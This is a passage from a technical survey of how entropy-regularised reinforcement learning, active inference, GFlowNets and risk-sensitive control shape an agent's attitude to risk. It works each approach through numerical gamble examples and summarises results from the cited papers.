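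The result depends on which entropy is maximised. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies the maximum entropy principle to distributions over whole sequences of decisions. In a deterministic environment, this gives each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its return. The approach suits problems such as drivers' route choices, one of its early applications, where turning left reliably leads to the road on the left. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2009) extends it to stochastic dynamics.

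Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show what goes wrong there. Without discounting, and from a fixed starting state, the entropy of the trajectory distribution splits into two sums over time steps:

entropy of trajectories = sum of H(next state | state, action) + sum of H(action | state)

The environment generates the first sum and the agent generates the second. Rewarding the total pays the agent for choosing actions with unpredictable outcomes.

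In the example, the entropy of winning or losing is −0.2 × ln 0.2 − 0.8 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.50. An objective equal to expected return plus total trajectory entropy therefore values the gamble at 0.8 + 0.50 = 1.30, above the safe option's 1. The agent gambles with probability 0.57, even though the winning probability stays at 0.2. So fixing the dynamics isn't quite sufficient, and the objective must also leave out the entropy that the environment contributes.

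Gleave and Toyer describe a second fault, which arises when someone simply multiplies the transition probabilities into the deterministic formula. This gives the trajectory posterior, which in effect adds ln p, a negative number, to the reward for an outcome of probability p. In their example, a safe route reaches the goal in two steps, while a shortcut reaches it in one step half the time and otherwise ends in disaster. The goal is worth 1 and the disaster −100. The formula subtracts only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 from the reward for reaching the goal by the shortcut, so it gives the shortcut a value of about 0.31. If rewards count on arrival, the formula ranks the shortcut above the safe route whenever the discount factor is below 0.31, though the shortcut's true average is −49.5.

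In inverse reinforcement learning, a wrong model of choice leads to wrong inferred rewards. Suppose a risk-neutral person gambles 45% of the time, and an observer knows everything except how much that person values a win. With the fixed-dynamics model, the observer recovers the correct value, 4. With the formula that multiplies in the probabilities, the observer infers only 1.96 from the same choice frequency. That formula models people as risk-seeking, so the observer mistakes ordinary caution for a weak desire for the prize.

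The replacement is *causal entropy*, which contains only the second sum. It comes from *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010), which studies systems that reveal information step by step. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), develops it at length. Maximising causal entropy while matching features gives the same backup that Levine derives, but with an inferred reward instead of a given one.

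"Causal" means that each action's probability depends only on what the agent could have known at the time. Ordinary conditional entropy measures how uncertain the actions are given all the states, including later ones. In the example gamble, a win or a loss shows that the agent gambled, and the payment of 1 shows that it didn't. The conditional entropy of the choice given the outcome is therefore zero, even for an agent that tossed a coin to decide. The causal entropy of that agent's choice is ln 2, about 0.69.

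A second reason to prefer causal entropy is that it also works for problems with no final step. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024), in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework*, point out that the usual maximum-entropy formulation fails for these problems because the distribution over infinitely long paths is ill-defined. Causal entropy is a sum over steps, so discounting keeps it finite. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, replace the discounted sum with the long-run average causal entropy per step. They recover policies close to the demonstrators' in simulations of malware spread and consumer choice, where each individual responds to the behaviour of a large population.

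Some later methods still rely on the older assumption that the dynamics are deterministic. Exact causal-entropy methods need a complete table of the dynamics, which is impractical for large problems. Gleave and Toyer explain that guided cost learning, a well-known method for larger problems, is based on the 2008 model and is sound only under deterministic dynamics. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which is also widely used, can be derived from causal entropy, but many of its main guarantees also require determinism.

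### Distributions over whole policies

Another way to hold the dynamics fixed is to define the probability distribution over policies instead of trajectories. Each policy's expected return is divided by a temperature, and the policy's weight is the exponential of the result. The expectation averages over the environment's randomness before the exponential is applied, so policies with the same expected return get the same weight, however much their returns vary. Laidlaw and Dragan proposed such a distribution as a model of human behaviour in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022).

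On the example gamble, the two approaches agree. If the distribution covers just the two policies "always safe" and "always gamble", their weights are e^1 and e^0.8, and the second has probability 0.45. The approaches differ when the agent rarely faces a choice. Suppose that it reaches some state with probability 0.1 and must choose there between payoffs of 2 and 0:

| Method | Comparison at that state | Probability of the better action |
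|---|---|---|
| Fixed dynamics | e² against e⁰ | 0.88 |
| Distribution over policies | e^0.2 against e⁰ | 0.55 |

Choosing badly in that state lowers a policy's expected return by only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so good and bad policies get nearly equal weight. Under fixed dynamics, the low chance of reaching the state scales down the payoff and the entropy bonus there equally, so the balance between them doesn't change. If the state were reached once in a thousand episodes, the action there would be almost random under the distribution over policies, while the fixed-dynamics method would still pick the better action with probability 0.88.

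The order reverses when a choice recurs. If every episode visits the state twice, a policy that picks the better action gains 4, and a policy drawn from the distribution picks that action with probability 0.98. It also picks the same action on both visits, because one draw fixes the whole policy, whereas an agent that holds the dynamics fixed draws its action again on each visit.

Laidlaw and Dragan wanted this consistency because people often repeat the same mistake, and a model that treats each mistake as independent can't use the first to predict the next. With a distribution over policies, an observer can update on a person's early actions and predict the later ones better. The distribution is hard to compute, since even ten states with two actions each allow 1,024 deterministic policies, and Laidlaw and Dragan approximate it with neural networks.

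The fixed-dynamics method is generally the better choice for an agent that has to act, because the agent's competence in an emergency doesn't depend on how often emergencies happen. A distribution over policies is more plausible as a model of people, who tend to be bad at things they rarely practise.

### Too much randomness

Fixing the dynamics removes the unwanted risk attitude but leaves the entropy bonus. In *VIREL* (2019), which proposes a different inference framework, Fellows, Mahajan and colleagues object to the entropy bonus, arguing that maximum-entropy methods have difficulty learning deterministic policies, although an ordinary decision problem always has a deterministic optimal policy.

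Small amounts of randomness add up over many choices, so an agent that picks the better action with probability 0.88 makes twenty such choices without a mistake only 8% of the time. The entropy bonus can also change where the agent goes. For example, an agent might choose between a certain reward of 1 and a room with ten buttons, each of which gives a reward of 0.9. Pressing a button at random earns an entropy bonus of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. At temperature 1, the room is therefore worth 3.20 to the agent, which enters it with probability 0.90.

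Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty relative to a uniform reference policy removes that preference for rooms with many buttons, because pressing a button at random adds no bonus or penalty. The room is then worth 0.9, and the agent enters it with probability 0.48. Liu notes that the entropy bonus and the KL penalty coincide when the reference is uniform and every state has the same number of actions, but the room violates the second condition.

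Neither version removes the randomness itself. Levine proposes lowering the temperature, because the policy approaches the ordinary optimal one as the temperature approaches zero. With the entropy bonus, the agent prefers the sure payment to the room when the temperature is below about 0.04. But the right temperature depends on the size of the rewards, and an agent that becomes deterministic too early may stop trying actions that it has undervalued. Fellows and colleagues tie the temperature to the error in the agent's value estimates, so the policy is random while the estimates are poor and becomes deterministic as they improve.

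Gleave and Toyer explain that the randomness is useful in inverse reinforcement learning because it lets the model treat a demonstrator's suboptimal actions as random mistakes. A model of a perfect agent would assign zero probability to many real demonstrations.

### Uncertainty about the dynamics

The derivation also assumes that the dynamics it holds fixed are known, or at least that sampling will reveal them. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu make this their main criticism in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020). An agent that is still learning has to consider what it will learn from its actions, and the usual formulation of control as inference leaves that out.

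Suppose, for instance, that a slot machine either pays 4 on every play, with probability 0.2, or never pays, and that the agent has 100 plays to divide between the machine and a safe payment of 1. A single play has the same distribution as the example gamble, with a mean of 0.8. But here the agent is uncertain about which kind of machine it has, and one play is enough to find out. Trying the machine once and then staying with the better option earns about 159 on average, while always taking the safe payment earns 100.

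If the agent averages over the two possibilities and holds that average fixed, it treats every play as a new gamble with a 0.2 probability of winning. It then tries the machine only because its policy is random. At temperature 1 it soon does so, with probability 0.45 on each play. At temperature 0.05 the probability falls to 0.018, an average wait of about 56 plays, and at 0.02 the average wait is about 22,000 plays. Lowering the temperature, the standard way to reduce excess randomness, therefore makes this problem much worse.

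O'Donoghue and colleagues show that a small change repairs the framework and leads to an existing algorithm called K-learning. K-learning applies the logarithm of an average exponential to the agent's uncertainty about values. The same formula made inference too optimistic in random environments, but here it makes the agent optimistic about what it doesn't know, so the agent tests an unknown machine and corrects its belief. If the agent were instead optimistic about a roulette wheel whose odds it already knew, it would only place more losing bets, because playing doesn't change the odds.

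In *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023), Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue return to the question and consider a different posterior, the probability that the optimal policy visits each state and action, given the agent's uncertainty about the environment. They prove that a policy based on this posterior explores efficiently. Computing the posterior exactly is intractable, so they derive an approximation, VAPOR, which has its own guarantee.

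This criticism doesn't apply to the fixed-dynamics result for a known environment, and in principle the result extends to unknown environments too. If the state includes the agent's current beliefs, then learning is another transition, and the backup E[V(s′)] gives the first play of the slot machine its full value of about 159, apart from the entropy terms. There are usually too many possible beliefs to do this calculation exactly, so approximations are needed. Any such approximation has to distinguish randomness that will persist from ignorance that experience can remove, since averaging over the two hides the difference.

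## Matching a target distribution over outcomes

A designer can specify how often each outcome should occur, instead of giving the agent a return to maximise. The agent then acts so that its outcomes follow this target distribution as closely as possible. Even if it knows the true odds of every gamble, it may be risk-seeking or risk-averse, depending on the target and the measure of distance from it.

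### Preferences as a probability distribution

*Active inference* is a framework from theoretical neuroscience that treats perception, learning and action as parts of one statistical process. An active-inference agent has a *preference distribution* instead of a reward function. This distribution gives a probability to every state the agent might end up in, and the agent chooses actions that bring the distribution of its predicted states close to it. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, work out when such an agent also maximises reward. An agent that can fully observe the state minimises its *expected free energy*, which in this case is the KL divergence of the predicted state distribution from the preferred one. To include rewards, they make the preferred probability of each state proportional to the exponential of its reward.

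At temperature 1, the payoffs 0, 1 and 4 in the example have preferred probabilities of 0.017, 0.047 and 0.936. The safe action always pays 1, so its divergence is ln(1/0.047) ≈ 3.07. The gamble's divergence is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.936) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.017) ≈ 2.77, which is smaller, so the agent gambles.

Da Costa and colleagues split the divergence into two parts, which explain the choice. Up to a constant,

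−divergence = expected reward + entropy of the outcomes

The gamble therefore scores 0.8 + 0.50 = 1.30 and the safe action scores 1. The gamble had the same score in inverse reinforcement learning when path entropy was rewarded. The preference distribution contains only rewards, so it has no transition probabilities to cancel the entropy from random transitions.

The resulting attitude differs from that of an agent with exponential utility:

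| Gamble | Mean | Variance | Certainty equivalent, outcome matching | Certainty equivalent, exponential utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 | 0.8 | 2.56 | 1.30 | 2.46 |
| 1.6 with probability 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.49 | 1.09 |

An agent with exponential utility prefers the gamble with the larger prize, while an agent that matches outcomes prefers the one whose result is harder to predict, even though its variance is only a quarter as large. The entropy bonus for a gamble with two outcomes is at most ln 2. If the reward for losing were −100, the gamble would score about −78.7 and the outcome-matching agent would refuse it, but an agent that conditions on success would still take it.

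However, the bound depends on how finely the designer describes the outcomes. Suppose the machine shows one of ten symbols at random whenever the agent loses, and the state records the symbol. The entropy rises by 0.8 × ln 10 ≈ 1.84 and the gamble's score rises to 3.14, although the payoffs and their probabilities are unchanged. An agent with this objective would accept a lower expected payoff in exchange for more varied losing outcomes.

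The active inference literature calls this divergence *risk*, and Da Costa and colleagues associate minimising it with risk-averse decisions. In the example, which uses their exponential preferences, minimising it leads to risk-seeking decisions instead. The certainty equivalent can't fall below the mean, because entropy is never negative for a finite set of outcomes.

Other preference distributions can produce risk aversion. Suppose the preferred temperature of a room follows a bell curve around 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 1. Three heaters all average 20 degrees, with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2. Their divergences are 0.32, 0 and 0.81, so the agent avoids the most erratic heater but also prefers the middle one to the steadiest. A heater that held the room at exactly 20 degrees would have an infinite divergence. Da Costa and colleagues also illustrate preference matching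 with bell curves, but in their example the agent can change only the centre of its predictions and not their spread, so its attitude to spread never affects its choice.

### Lowering the temperature

At other temperatures, the gamble's certainty equivalent is 0.8 + 0.50 × temperature, so the agent prefers the safe action when the temperature is below about 0.4. Da Costa and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature goes to zero, the action sequence that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. Among sequences with equal expected reward, the agent picks the one whose future states have the most entropy.

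They also misleadingly describe the limit as choosing the actions that put the most probability on the highest-reward states. The gamble puts probability 0.2 on the best payoff, 4, and the safe action puts none there, yet in the limit the agent chooses the safe action because its expected payoff is 1, compared with 0.8 for the gamble. The theorem is about the choices the agent makes at low but positive temperatures. If the designer sets the temperature to exactly zero, all the preferred probability sits on the payoff of 4, both actions have infinite divergence, and the objective can't rank them.

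The standard active-inference scheme scores sequences of actions fixed in advance. Da Costa and colleagues show that, even at a low temperature, it is guaranteed to maximise reward only when planning one step ahead. Suppose an agent can take a sure 0.6, or enter a game in which it watches a coin land and then names the side, winning 1 if it is right. If the agent enters the game with a fixed sequence, it names the same side however the coin lands, so it wins half the time and the sequence scores 0.5. At a low temperature, an agent using the standard scheme therefore takes the 0.6, although it could be sure of winning 1 by naming the side it saw. *Sophisticated inference*, a recursive version, works backwards from the last step and assumes that the agent will choose well at each later state. It values the game at 1, and Da Costa and colleagues prove that its low-temperature limit maximises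 reward over any finite number of steps.

### Where the model puts the randomness

If the agent sees the state only through noisy observations, expected free energy has a further term, *ambiguity*, which is the average entropy of the observations once the state is known. In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) write expected free energy as risk plus ambiguity, where risk is now the divergence of predicted observations from preferred ones. Minimising the sum steers the agent away from states that produce unpredictable observations.

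This makes the agent's risk attitude depend on how the modeller describes the same machine. If the state includes the win or loss and the agent observes it reliably, ambiguity is zero and the gamble scores 1.30, so the agent is risk-seeking. If the state is just "playing the machine" and the payoff is a noisy observation, ambiguity is 0.50, which cancels the entropy bonus. The gamble then scores 0.80, and the agent is risk-neutral.

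In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) examine where the bonus comes from. They write expected free energy as a term for how well the observations fit the preferences, minus the *information gain*, which is how much the agent expects to learn about the state. Because the agent minimises the total, it seeks information. Proponents usually justify this objective by arguing that organisms minimise free energy in the present and so must also minimise it in the future. Millidge and colleagues construct what they consider the natural extension to the future, the *free energy of the future*, and find that it doesn't reward exploration. Expected free energy equals this quantity minus the information gain, so they conclude that the drive to explore comes from how expected free energy is defined, not from minimising free energy.

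They then propose a replacement, the *free energy of the expected future*. It is the divergence between the predicted and desired distributions over states and observations together. It keeps the information gain and adds a bonus for observations that are unpredictable even when the state is known. Applied to the example with exponential preferences, the three objectives give these certainty equivalents:

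| Objective | Win or loss is part of the state | Win or loss is noise in the observation |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected free energy | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 1.30 | 1.30 |

The proposal removes the dependence on whether the state includes the win or loss, but it does so by making the agent risk-seeking in both cases. When the state does include it, the information gain of 0.50 comes only from learning whether the agent won, which doesn't help with the next play.

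### When the frequencies are the goal

None of this is a fault if the designer wants outcomes to occur with given frequencies. Suppose the task is to imitate a slot machine that pays 4 one time in five. The example gamble matches this target exactly, so its divergence is zero, while the safe action's is infinite. An agent that preferred the safe action for its higher mean would fail the task.

There are more realistic cases in science. A chemist searching for drugs may want many different promising molecules, rather than copies of the one a computer model scores highest. A statistician may want to sample possible causal explanations in proportion to how plausible each one is.

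Da Costa and colleagues also defend the entropy term as a way of keeping the agent's options open. This defence holds if the agent will later choose among the states it has kept within reach, but entropy that comes from chance doesn't give it that choice. For example, a roulette wheel has many possible outcomes, but the agent can't choose which one occurs.

A preference distribution is therefore a good specification when its probabilities represent how often each outcome should occur, but a poor one when they represent how much better one outcome is than another, as when someone converts rewards into probabilities only to use the mathematics. In the heater example, most people would want the steadiest heater, and would have drawn the bell curve to show which temperatures are tolerable.

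### Targets proportional to the reward

If payoffs are never negative, the target can be proportional to the payoff instead of exponential in it. An outcome with payoff 4 should then occur four times as often as one with payoff 1. Conditioning with such weights was exactly risk-neutral, because the agent's overestimate of its luck cancelled the risk aversion of a logarithmic reward.

Holding the dynamics fixed removes the overestimate, but the logarithm remains. Fitting a policy to this target means maximising the expected logarithm of the payoff plus the entropy of the agent's choices. For the gamble, the expected logarithm is 0.2 × ln 4 + 0.8 × ln 0, which is minus infinity. The certainty equivalent is therefore zero, so the agent never gambles.

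The same step that made exponential weights risk-neutral makes proportional weights extremely risk-averse. The agent would choose a sure penny over a gamble that pays a fortune but has a one-in-a-million chance of paying nothing. If every available action has some chance of paying nothing, all of them score minus infinity and the agent has no basis for choosing.

With less extreme payoffs the effect is smaller, but the agent is still strongly risk-averse. If losing paid 0.5, the gamble's mean would be 1.2, and its certainty equivalent would be 4^0.2 × 0.5^0.8 ≈ 0.76, so the agent would still prefer the sure 1. It would choose the gamble only if losing paid more than about 0.71, which would make the gamble's mean more than about 1.37.

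Designers often add a constant to every payoff to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. This also makes the agent less cautious, and larger constants have a larger effect. Adding 1 to each payoff in the original gamble, then subtracting it from the result, gives a certainty equivalent of 0.38. Doing the same with 10 gives 0.70, and with 100 gives 0.79, which is close to the mean.

### Generative flow networks

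*Generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, are agents trained to build objects, such as molecules, with probability proportional to a positive reward. Training treats reward as a quantity that flows through the construction process. The flow into each finished object must equal its reward, and the flow into an unfinished object must equal the total flow out of it. At each step, the agent picks a continuation with probability proportional to its flow.

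Suppose the first choice is between left and right. Left leads to a choice between objects with rewards of 1 and 2, and right leads to a single object with reward 6. The flows are 3 to the left and 6 to the right, so the agent goes right with probability 2/3. It builds the three objects with probabilities 1/9, 2/9 and 6/9, in proportion to their rewards.

*Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) relates this to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which maximises return plus the entropy of the agent's choices. If each object can be built in only one way, the two approaches agree, and a state's value is the temperature times the logarithm of its flow. They differ when an object can be built in several ways. Suppose molecules A and B have equal rewards, but the agent can assemble A in two orders and B in only one. Maximum-entropy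 learning builds A two-thirds of the time. Flow matching builds each half the time, because the flows along A's two routes must add up to A's reward. Deleu and colleagues show that correcting the rewards for the number of routes makes the two approaches equivalent if the environment is deterministic.

Matching the target distribution is harder when transitions are random. *Stochastic Generative Flow Networks* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which two outcomes should occur in proportion to their rewards, 1/3 and 2/3 of the time, but a standard GFlowNet produces them 5/12 and 7/12 of the time. The paper's solution is to split each transition into two steps. The agent's action leads to an intermediate state, and the environment then moves to the next state at random. Only the agent's probabilities can be adjusted, and a second network estimates the environment's probabilities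 from experience.

The split keeps the agent from treating chance as its own choice, but it can leave the flow conditions without a solution. Suppose each outcome of the example gamble has a reward equal to the exponential of its payoff. A win has reward 54.6 and must receive a fifth of the gamble's flow, so the gamble's flow must be 54.6/0.2 = 273. A loss has reward 1 and must receive four fifths, which requires a flow of 1/0.8 = 1.25, so no flow satisfies both conditions. Jiralerspong, Sun and colleagues (2023) identify this general problem in *Expected Flow Networks in Stochastic Environments and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. They add that, since training can't bring every error to zero, the best compromise can depend on which transitions the agent trains on.

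Stochastic GFlowNets minimise squared errors between logarithms of flows. The logarithm of the gamble's flow is then a compromise between the two requirements, the probability-weighted average of their logarithms, 0.2 × ln 273 + 0.8 × ln 1.25 ≈ 1.30. Averaging ln(reward / outcome probability) gives the expected log reward plus the entropy of chance, which was also the gamble's score in active inference.

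Jiralerspong and colleagues instead propose *expected flow networks*, which average the flows themselves. At a point where the environment moves, the flow must equal the average flow of the possible next states, weighted by their true probabilities. They prove that this condition always has exactly one solution if only one route leads to each state. The gamble's flow is then 11.72, the same as its weight when the agent conditions on success.

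The two methods value the example gamble as follows:

| Method | Reward assigned to an outcome | Certainty equivalent | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic GFlowNet (averages log flows) | exponential of the payoff | 1.30 | 0.57 |
| Expected flow network (averages flows) | exponential of the payoff | 2.46 | 0.81 |
| Stochastic GFlowNet (averages log flows) | the payoff | 0 | 0 |
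| Expected flow network (averages flows) | the payoff | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The last two rows are limits, because expected flow networks require strictly positive rewards and the logarithm of a zero reward is infinite. With a reward of 0.01 for losing, the probabilities of gambling are 0.05 and 0.45.

### What the experiments measured

Pan and colleagues tested their method on several construction tasks in which the environment sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one. In the hardest, the agent built chains of up to 60 amino acids, and a neural network scored their ability to kill microbes. The environment interfered with one action in ten. They drew 2,048 chains from each trained agent and reported the average score of the best 100 and the number of distinct high-scoring groups, over three runs:

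| Method | Average of the best 100 | High-scoring groups found |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic GFlowNet | 0.834 ± 0.023 | 19.5 ± 2.5 |
| Standard GFlowNet | 0.748 ± 0.048 | 3.0 ± 3.0 |
| Soft actor-critic | 0.754 ± 0.047 | 4.33 ± 1.33 |

The stochastic GFlowNet improves greatly on a standard GFlowNet, especially in variety, which supports modelling the environment's randomness separately. The comparison with soft actor-critic, a widely used maximum-entropy method, is less secure. Jiralerspong and colleagues wrote their own version of soft actor-critic for a DNA-design task from Pan and colleagues' study. Their version did better than that study had reported, and often better than the stochastic GFlowNet.

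In that task, the agent builds a sequence of eight DNA letters, and the reward is the sequence's predicted binding strength to a protein, raised to a power. A higher power concentrates the target distribution on the best sequences. Jiralerspong and colleagues found that when the power was high, expected flow networks outperformed the other methods on both the quality of the best 100 sequences and variety. They attribute the difference to the conditions for stochastic GFlowNets, which more often have no solution when the power is high.

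The two methods' attitudes to risk suggest another contributing cause. Take a gamble that pays 4 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0.5, with a mean of 1.2, and let the reward be the payoff raised to a power:

| Power | Certainty equivalent, averaging flows | Certainty equivalent, averaging log flows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2.35 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 0.80 |

As the power rises, an expected flow network becomes strongly risk-seeking and a stochastic GFlowNet becomes risk-averse. A score based on the best 100 of 2,048 samples favours risk-seeking because it leaves out the failures. This is a sensible measure for a laboratory that can discard bad candidates cheaply. If every sample counted, the average over all 2,048 would be more useful for comparing the methods.

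Jiralerspong and colleagues also applied their method to board games, where each player treats the opponent's moves as the environment. A win has reward e^λ, a draw 1 and a loss e^−λ, for a chosen number λ. Because the method averages these rewards, its utility is exponential, and λ controls how risk-seeking it is. An agent that counted a draw as half a win would need at least a 50% chance of winning to give up a certain draw for a gamble between winning and losing. An agent using this method would need a 12% chance with λ = 2, and about one chance in 22,000 with λ = 10.

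The first version also favoured positions with many continuations. For example, with λ = 2 an immediate win has a flow of 7.4, while a move that leads to ten different draws has a flow of 10. Jiralerspong and colleagues saw agents pass up wins for this reason, and corrected the problem by dividing each reward by the number of moves available to the player along the route.

With the correction, the agents with λ = 10 and 15 won almost every game of Connect-4 against an open-source version of AlphaZero, and their ratings were about 800 Elo points higher. This version of AlphaZero wasn't a strong opponent, because it used only 25 iterations of tree search. After three hours of training on one graphics processor, an agent chose the optimal move in over 80% of positions. In noughts and crosses, where good play leads to a draw, the ratings were 335 for λ = 2, 338 for λ = 10 and 231 for λ = 15.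 Excessive gambling could explain the lower rating at λ = 15, but that rating has an uncertainty of ±91, and the experiment didn't rule out other explanations, such as unstable training.

Expected flow networks have a guaranteed solution only when each object can be built in just one way. Deleu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no apparent consensus on how to guarantee a suitable policy when the environment is random and objects can be built in several ways. They consider determinism a mild restriction, since an expert usually designs the construction process and can make it deterministic. That is reasonable for a molecule assembled in a computer's memory, but less so when the agent's actions are carried out in a laboratory. Pan and colleagues give the example of a protein synthesis method that can produce variants of the requested protein.

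## Setting a risk attitude on purpose

When an agent conditions on success, lowering the temperature makes it both more decisive and more risk-seeking. A designer who wants a decisive but cautious agent needs two separate parameters, one to set how random the agent's choices are and another to set its attitude to randomness in the environment.

### Separate temperatures for choice and chance

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, describe a decision tree in which every node has its own *inverse temperature*, which is 1 divided by the temperature. At some nodes the agent picks the branch, and at others the environment does. With κ for a node's inverse temperature, its value is

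value = (1/κ) × log E[exp(κ × (reward + value of next node))]

E averages over the branches, using the reference policy at the agent's nodes and the true dynamics at the environment's. The calculation runs from the end of the tree to the start. The value approaches that of the best branch as κ goes to infinity, the ordinary average as κ goes to zero, and that of the worst branch as κ goes to minus infinity. The formula therefore covers planning in a random environment (best branch, then average), play against a perfect opponent (best, then worst), and games such as backgammon, which have both an opponent and dice.

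From here on, α is the inverse temperature of the agent's choices and κ that of chance. The example gamble's certainty equivalent is its mean of 0.80 at κ = 0, and 2.46 at κ = +1, which is the optimistic backup. At κ = −1 it is

−log(0.2 × e⁻⁴ + 0.8) ≈ 0.22

A positive κ therefore gives risk-seeking and a negative κ gives caution. The agent then compares the result with the safe payment of 1, and α determines how sharply:

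| | κ = −1 | κ = 0 | κ = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent | 0.22 | 0.80 | 2.46 |
| Probability of gambling, α = 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Probability of gambling, α = 1 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Probability of gambling, α = 10 | 0.0004 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

κ determines which option the agent values more, and α determines how consistently it picks that option. Conditioning on success forces κ and α to be equal. The agent values the gamble more than the safe payment only when κ exceeds about 0.14.

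κ can also differ between kinds of uncertainty. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) use this in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* to explain a betting pattern that Ellsberg reported in 1961. People choose between a box whose mix of black and white balls they know and a box whose mix they don't know. Most bet on the known box both when black wins and when white wins. No single belief about the unknown box explains both bets, because a box with few black balls has many white ones. A negative κ for the unknown mix and a κ of zero for the draw explain both. If half the balls in the known box are black and a win pays 1, that box is worth 0.50 on either bet. If all mixes are equally likely and κ = −1 for the mix, the unknown box is worth 0.46 on either bet.

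But an observer can't infer κ from behaviour alone, and κ describes a risk attitude only if the rewards are known. Ortega and colleagues show that a designer can replace any nonzero κ with another and adjust the rewards so that values and choices stay the same. For example, an agent with κ = −1 that receives 0.92 for winning and 4.92 for losing also values the gamble at 2.46. This agent is cautious because it values the gamble below its mean of 4.12.

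### Exponential utility

The same formula follows from expected utility. Let the utility of a return x be e^(κx) if κ is positive and −e^(κx) if κ is negative, so that more is always better. For a gamble with return R, the certainty equivalent c then satisfies

e^(κc) = E[e^(κR)], so c = (1/κ) × log E[e^(κR)]

With κ = −1, going from 0 to 1 raises utility by 0.63, but going from 1 to 4 raises it by only 0.35, so an agent that has one unit would turn down an even chance of losing it or gaining three more. Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic*, credit Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972) with first describing this objective.

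When κ is small, the average of e^(κR) is roughly 1 + κE[R] + κ²E[R²]/2. Its logarithm is roughly κE[R] + (κ²/2) × (E[R²] − E[R]²), and dividing by κ gives

c ≈ mean + (κ/2) × variance

| κ | Exact certainty equivalent | Mean and variance only |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.22 | −0.48 |
| −0.1 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 2.46 | 2.08 |

The approximation is good for κ near 0 but fails at κ = −1, where it gives the gamble a value below its worst payoff. It is exact for every κ if the return is normally distributed.

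### The helper and the adversary

The equivalence between exponential utility and movable odds also holds for cautious agents. Let p be the true odds, q any other odds, and q* the odds obtained by reweighting p by e^(κR). Then

mean under q − (1/κ) × KL(q, p) = c − (1/κ) × KL(q, q*)

KL divergence is never negative and is zero when q equals q*, so c is the maximum of the left-hand side if κ is positive and the minimum if κ is negative. A risk-seeking agent acts as if a helper could shift the odds in its favour, and a cautious agent acts as if an adversary could shift them against it. In both cases, the shift incurs a penalty of 1/|κ| per unit of KL divergence.

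At κ = +1, the helper raises the probability of winning from 0.2 to 0.93, as conditioning on success did. At κ = −1, the adversary lowers it to 0.005. The mean payoff is then 0.02, and adding the adversary's penalty of 0.20 gives the certainty equivalent of 0.22.

The adversary also provides a guarantee against errors in the model. If the true odds are q instead of p, the mean return is still at least c − KL(q, p)/|κ|. For example, if the real probability of winning is 0.1, the KL divergence is about 0.04, so the guaranteed mean return at κ = −1 is at least 0.18, and the actual mean is 0.4. The bound is loose here, but it holds for every q. A designer who cares only about average return may therefore want some caution if the model is unreliable.

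### Control as inference with Rényi divergence

Ito and Kashima set the risk attitude through the parameter η of the Rényi divergence. The divergence of order 1 + η between distributions p and q is

(1/η) × log E[(p/q)^η], with the average taken under p

This becomes KL divergence as η approaches zero. Let p be the trajectory distribution of the policy and q the trajectory posterior. The transition probabilities cancel in the ratio, as they did under KL divergence, and leave

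(1/η) × log E[exp(η × (cost + sum of log π(a|s)))]

up to a constant, where cost means minus the return. This is exponential utility with κ = −η, so a positive η is cautious. A higher order gives more weight to trajectories that are much more common under the policy than in the posterior. Losing gambles are trajectories of this kind, which is why raising the order makes the agent avoid them.

The exponent also multiplies the policy's log-probabilities, so η might seem to affect the agent's choices and its attitude to chance together. Ito and Kashima show that it doesn't. In terms of rewards, their backup is

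Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − (1/η) × log E[exp(−η × V(s′))]

V(s) and the policy are computed from Q(s, a) in the same way as in Levine's fixed-dynamics backup. η appears only in the part of the backup that handles the environment's transitions, and α stays at 1. In the example, the agent gambles with probability 0.31 at η = 1, and this rises towards 0.45 as η approaches 0 and towards 0.81 as η approaches −1. The order of the divergence must be positive, so the method covers every κ below 1.

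They also derive a version that replaces the log-probabilities with a bonus for Rényi entropy. The formula for the policy is the same, but η now affects the value of having a choice. A room with ten equally good buttons earns a bonus of 2.30 in the original version at any η, but 4.61 in the Rényi-entropy version at η = 0.5. The original is therefore better for setting the two attitudes separately.

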